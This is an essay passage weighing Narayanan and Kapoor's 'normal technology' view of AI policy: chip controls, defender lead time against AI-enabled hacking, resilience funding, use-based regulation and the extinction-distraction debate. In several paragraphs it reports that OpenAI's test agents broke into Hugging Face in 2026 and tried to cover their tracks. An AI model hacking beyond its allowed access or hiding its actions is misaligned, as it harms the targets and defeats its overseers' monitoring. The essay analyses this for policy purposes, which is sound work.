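Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will abuse powers over AI, and one of their examples is the American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* explains that Anthropic's contract with the defence department barred some uses of its models in mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Anthropic wouldn't drop those limits, the department went beyond cancelling the contract and applied a label it usually reserves for companies such as Huawei. This is a good reason to distrust unchecked executive power, but a weaker argument against safety rules, because the government was punishing a company for restricting how its models could be used.

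### Uranium, encryption and bug-finding tools

Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs material such as enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public, well-funded rivals can match the best models within months, and anyone who has a model's files can copy them.

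Advanced computer chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Limiting their supply limits who can train a frontier model and how many copies anyone can run, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard America's export controls on chips as a modest measure. But limiting chips can't withdraw a model that has already been published, and the controls weaken as training costs fall.

If AI is harder to contain than uranium, it is in that respect harder to manage, and the hazard is no smaller. The contrast does suggest a remedy, which is to control whichever steps are still physical. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and they want better tracking of dangerous biological materials. These measures are also a form of nonproliferation, but they restrict a weapon's ingredients rather than the software.

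They also fear that restrictions will keep growing. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, license new releases and perhaps control where researchers travel. They therefore ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop. Supporters ought to answer, but a government can stop partway, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept when they treat chip controls as modest.

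Their historical examples are better evidence for caution about restrictions than for avoiding them altogether. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read encrypted messages, and investigated a programmer under an arms-export law. The restrictions largely ended after court rulings and changes of policy, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI, because it mainly protects its users, while a model that can break into computers is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

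Automated bug-finding tools are a closer precedent. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers because they have better access to the systems they are testing. With a fuzzer, however, a skilled person still has to turn the crash into a break-in. The newest AI models can do that too, as tests on simulated company networks have shown. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier changes of this kind were painful and that attackers had the advantage for a time.

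### What a four-month lead would buy

Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to five months on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. If a government restricted every new closed model with dangerous hacking skills, and criminals got a downloadable model with the same skills four months later, whether the delay helped would depend on what defenders did in those months.

Let L be the time before attackers get the ability, A the time before defenders get it, and D the time defenders then need to find and fix their flaws. Attackers can exploit those flaws for

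A + D − L months, or zero if this is negative.

| Time needed for repairs (D) | Open release (L = 0, A = 0) | Defenders get it first (L = 4, A = 0) | Nobody gets it early (L = 4, A = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months exposed | 0 | 3 |
| 6 months | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 months | 12 | 8 | 12 |

If nobody gets early access, the restriction delays the dangerous period by four months without reducing the damage. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes a similar problem during the July 2026 attack, when Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself, so it turned to Chinese ones.

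Early access for defenders is much more useful, but its value depends on how quickly they can act. Help Net Security's *Most organizations need six months or longer* (2026) reports on a survey of 8,000 security professionals by Cisco, which sells security products. Only 21% said their organisation could switch on a new security control within six months, even after approving the budget. The answers are self-reported, and a software update is often quicker than a new control, but a four-month lead would still leave many organisations exposed for some time. One security chief in India recalled an incident in which nobody was sure who had the authority to shut down the affected systems.

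New models also keep finding new flaws. If a new model appears every four months, an organisation that needs a year for repairs will always have three sets of flaws that attackers can exploit. Giving the organisation access to each model four months early cuts this to two, but it will be fully protected only if it learns to make repairs within four months.

People who think restricting a model gives defenders useful time assume that defenders get the model first, that fixing flaws takes months instead of years, and that attackers can't steal the model or build their own before the fixes are done. Those who think restriction only delays the harm assume that fixing flaws will stay slow or that new flaws will appear as fast as defenders fix old ones.

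The evidence on these assumptions is mixed. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta, argues that AI has so far favoured defenders by helping them fix bugs and monitor networks, but he expects governments to turn downloadable models into powerful cyberweapons. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) reported three experts' warnings that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. At the end of the year, IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity* found that AI had made flaws much cheaper to find but not to fix. A chief executive it interviewed thought technology as a whole had become less secure that year, partly because so much new code comes from AI.

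Biology is different because human bodies can't be updated like software. The first widely authorised COVID-19 vaccines came almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Four months would do little for a defence as slow as a vaccine, but could be enough for DNA suppliers to improve how they screen orders.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that short restrictions can give defenders time to prepare, and they conclude that if nonproliferation gains only a few months, governments should urgently invest in resilience. They are right, but that is no reason to give up those months. The two policies can support each other, because resilience shortens repairs, and early access covers more of the dangerous period if repairs take less time.

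### Who will pay for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience has a political weakness. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and small businesses have to improve their security. The American government is not good at organising such work. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier because a president can do it alone.

Pandemics show how serious this weakness is. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* cites a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 international panels have made since the 2009 flu pandemic, probably because voters reward politicians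 for disaster relief but seldom for preparation.

This history makes it unfair to compare ideal resilience with the restrictions governments actually impose, because both depend on the same governments. In December 2026 a witness from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, was still asking Congress to "shore up our institutions", according to the institute's *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026).

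### What the summer of 2026 changed

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They now think it plausible that AI agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and they call for urgent action.

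They still regard the incidents as mainly a security problem. They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents will require new research. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. Such standards would be written for AI developers, so even the best-known defenders of the normal view now support some AI-specific regulation. These rules are still ordinary by the three marks because they respond to demonstrated failures and apply to the companies responsible.

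Thallam (2026) takes a similar position in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*. He blames faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress require companies to report such incidents.

Kapoor and Narayanan also believe the summer's incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, the idea that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for society to react. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still bad at covering their tracks and far from able to do serious harm. This is encouraging, but the record includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it can't show that every agent is bad at hiding.

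### Regulating uses instead of technologies

A common objection to special rules is that the law should punish harmful uses rather than regulate technologies. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a telephone or a chatbot. Laws about uses don't burden harmless users, and they don't go out of date whenever a new product appears. Narayanan and Kapoor generally favour this approach, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers. They warn that even broad categories of use can be too crude a basis for rules. An insurer might use AI to reject a claim, which could ruin someone, or to read typed text on a scanned form, which rarely harms anyone.

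This works well when the user can be identified, is within a court's reach and can pay for the damage. It works less well against a criminal abroad who uses a downloaded model, although restricting domestic developers won't stop that criminal either. Only defences that protect the target help then, such as a bank calling its customer before making an unusual payment.

The July incidents exposed a more serious gap in laws based on how customers use AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a research model that had no customers yet. A law on customer use would not have covered this, and a law against hacking is hard to apply when no person meant to hack anyone. Only the developer could have monitored the agents or limited their access. It therefore makes sense to regulate AI in hospitals and banks by use, and to place separate duties on developers for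 risks that only they can observe. Car law similarly sets speed limits for drivers and crash standards for manufacturers.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The distraction argument concerns priorities. In outline it runs:

1. Public and political attention is limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud and surveillance.
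3. Those harms are real, whereas extinction is speculative.
4. People should therefore talk less about extinction and stop building policy around it.

Even if all of this is correct, it doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small, because a warning can distract people whether or not the danger is real. The argument is about where attention should go, so it depends on whether step 2 is true.

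Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, and experiments support this. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more.

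These results are good evidence about the public but much weaker evidence about governments, because it is harder for an official to write two laws at once than for a reader to worry about two things at once. The EU's decision to delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not those for frontier models, fits the distraction argument. But the Commission had another reason to propose the delay, since the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

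Some critics make a different version of the complaint, that governments will believe what AI companies say about their products' power. Surveys of worried readers can't test that. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both help sustain an image of AI as supremely capable. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, call it a scandal that a science-fiction dream of the 1990s still shapes the debate.

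Critics often add that companies spread these fears as advertising or to obtain rules that suit them. AI as Normal Technology objects that the warnings may be sincere and still be wrong. A self-interested warning can also be correct, so a person's motives don't show whether the danger is real.

The neglect of pandemics also counts against step 4. Governments were ignoring advice about this well-understood danger, even though it was cheap to follow, long before most politicians had heard of extinction from AI. There is therefore little reason to expect that talking less about extinction would by itself bring more money or effort to AI's present harms. Several measures would also help with both present harms and extinction risk. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious incidents could cover both a biased hiring system and an escaped AI agent.
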